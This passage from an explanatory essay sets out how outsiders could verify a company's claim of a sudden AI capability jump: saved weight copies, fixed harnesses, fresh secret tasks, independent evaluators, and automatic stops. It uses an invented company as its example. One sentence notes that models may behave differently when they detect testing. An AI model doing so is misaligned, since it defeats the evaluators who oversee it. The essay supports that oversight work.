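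The proof also doesn't show that Claude suddenly improved. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, but the earlier attempt and this one may have differed in the model, the computing power and the amount of human help. Alpöge worked on the problem for about six weeks and chose the promising approach himself, and his announcement didn't name the version of Claude he used.

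### A procedure for checking

Before the run begins, the company should choose and publish the list of tests, the score that counts as human level, the version of the system and the number of attempts. It should also save a copy of the system at the start and another at the end, and publish a digital fingerprint of each so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. With the saved copies, testers could spend weeks examining a change that took minutes.

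It should also record failed attempts and all the compute and experience behind the result, counting from the first training run rather than from the start of the timed period. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its mathematics model failed to solve, because a list of successes alone can't show how reliable the model is.

Both copies should run with the same harness, tools, time limits and number of attempts, since Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter. Testers can also give the starting copy the harness from the end of the run. If that raises its score nearly as much as the whole run did, most of the gain came from the harness. The tests also have to stay the same. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with more tasks and new testing software, the estimates changed somewhat, even though the models hadn't changed.

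To check a claim of a sudden jump, outsiders should write hundreds of new tasks from many fields and keep the answers secret. Human experts should grade some of the tasks. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

People with a stated level of skill should attempt the same tasks as the AI, and the results should include their failed attempts. METR bases most of its task lengths on successful attempts by contractors who are new to the project. It warns that these times are probably too long, because professionals doing similar work in their own jobs know much more about the context.

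Testers should then wait a week or more and test the final copy again on fresh tasks, without the notes or examples from the original run. The model would lose anything it had learned only from its prompt but keep any changes to its weights. A second test with the notes would show how much of the gain depends on them.

Finally, outsiders should repeat the run from the saved first copy, using several random seeds, to see whether the gain appears again. A gain that appears in only one of ten runs would still be interesting, but it would support a different claim than a gain that appears consistently.

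The outsiders also need to be independent. OpenAI could legally stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol that relied on confidential information, though METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions. Mother Jones reports that during METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company offered a job to one of the assessment's co-authors. The co-author declined, and METR's rules would now require someone in that position to withdraw from the work.

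Reviewers should say separately whether a claim is true and whether the company's evidence supports it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

### An invented announcement

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield AI announces that its learning system "reached human level in twelve minutes". At the start, the system completed 2 of 20 professional tasks. Twelve minutes later, it completed 16.

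The difference is too large to be chance if Larkfield chose the system and the tasks beforehand. The 95% interval for a score of 2 out of 20 is about 1% to 32%, well below the interval for 16 out of 20. Something probably changed, but the announcement doesn't show that the system learned anything or that it is as capable as a person.

| Missing fact | Answer that would weaken the claim | Answer that would strengthen it |
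|---|---|---|
| The weights at the start | Larkfield had trained them for months | they were random |
| What changed | the harness or the prompt | the weights |
| Earlier practice | many attempts at similar tasks | none on similar tasks |
| Source of the tasks | a public benchmark | outsiders, after the run |
| Human results | professionals complete 19 of 20 | professionals complete 15 of 20 |
| Number of versions tested | 20, with only the best reported | one, named beforehand |
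| Score a week later, without notes | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The most useful missing facts are the state of the weights at the start and what changed afterwards. Suppose outsiders run the starting copy with the final harness, and it completes 15 of the 20 tasks. The system would then have had nearly all of the ability before the twelve minutes began, and Larkfield's engineers would only have given it better tools. The announcement would be wrong to credit learning for the jump, even if all its scores were accurate.

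If the weights did change but the system had already been pretrained for months, Larkfield may have a good fine-tuning method. The gain would be real and possibly valuable, but the twelve minutes would cover only the last stage of training.

If the weights were instead random at the start, and outsiders could repeat the result on new tasks, Larkfield would have made an extraordinary discovery about learning. In twelve minutes, the cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier examples can do about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 1/17,000 of the calculation in the 145-day run and about 1/35 of the estimate for a human upbringing. The system would still need much broader tests before anyone could call it human-level, because 20 tasks cover only a small part of what people can do.

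### What the checks would miss

The procedure can only find changes in abilities that somebody tests. A system might fail most tests for human-level intelligence but have become excellent at AI research, and that change could matter more than the others. Testers may also use a poor harness and underestimate both copies, so an ability that seems to appear during the run may have existed before it.

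Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The saved copies also stay fixed while the working system may keep improving, so by the time the results appear, they could describe a system the company no longer uses.

A company that wants to hide a jump can decline outside evaluation. According to Mother Jones, AI companies still decide how much access outside evaluators get, although state laws and other requirements for independent audits are slowly emerging. Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Evaluators already working inside a company might notice an unannounced jump, but only if they can see the relevant data.

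### Acting before the proof arrives

If a jump is real, waiting for several weeks of tests could be a serious mistake. People who expect dangerous AI soon often make this point, and they can do so without believing every announcement, because justifying a precaution can take much weaker evidence than establishing a fact.

Suppose someone gives Larkfield's claim one chance in a thousand before any test. A quick outside test produces a result that is 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 5%, so the claim is still probably false. But suppose a two-week pause would do some harm either way, and would prevent 100 times that much harm if the claim is true. The pause is then worthwhile at any probability above 1%.

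The weakness of this reasoning is that someone can choose the numbers to suit the conclusion. If they assume a large enough harm, even a rumour would seem to justify almost any measure. This is a reason to begin with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as stopping the run, cutting the system's network access, saving the copies and calling in outside testers. Those steps also preserve the evidence for a proper check. Permanent or very expensive measures should require more evidence.

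If a jump takes minutes, people may not have time to make even these decisions, so a company would have to set up an automatic stop before the run. A program could test the system every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and halt it if the score rose by more than a chosen amount. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the program would stop an ordinary run more than once a day on average.

Requiring a second alarm on fresh tasks ten minutes later would reduce false alarms to about one every 70 days, if the errors are independent. But it would also give a system that really was improving that fast another ten minutes to run.
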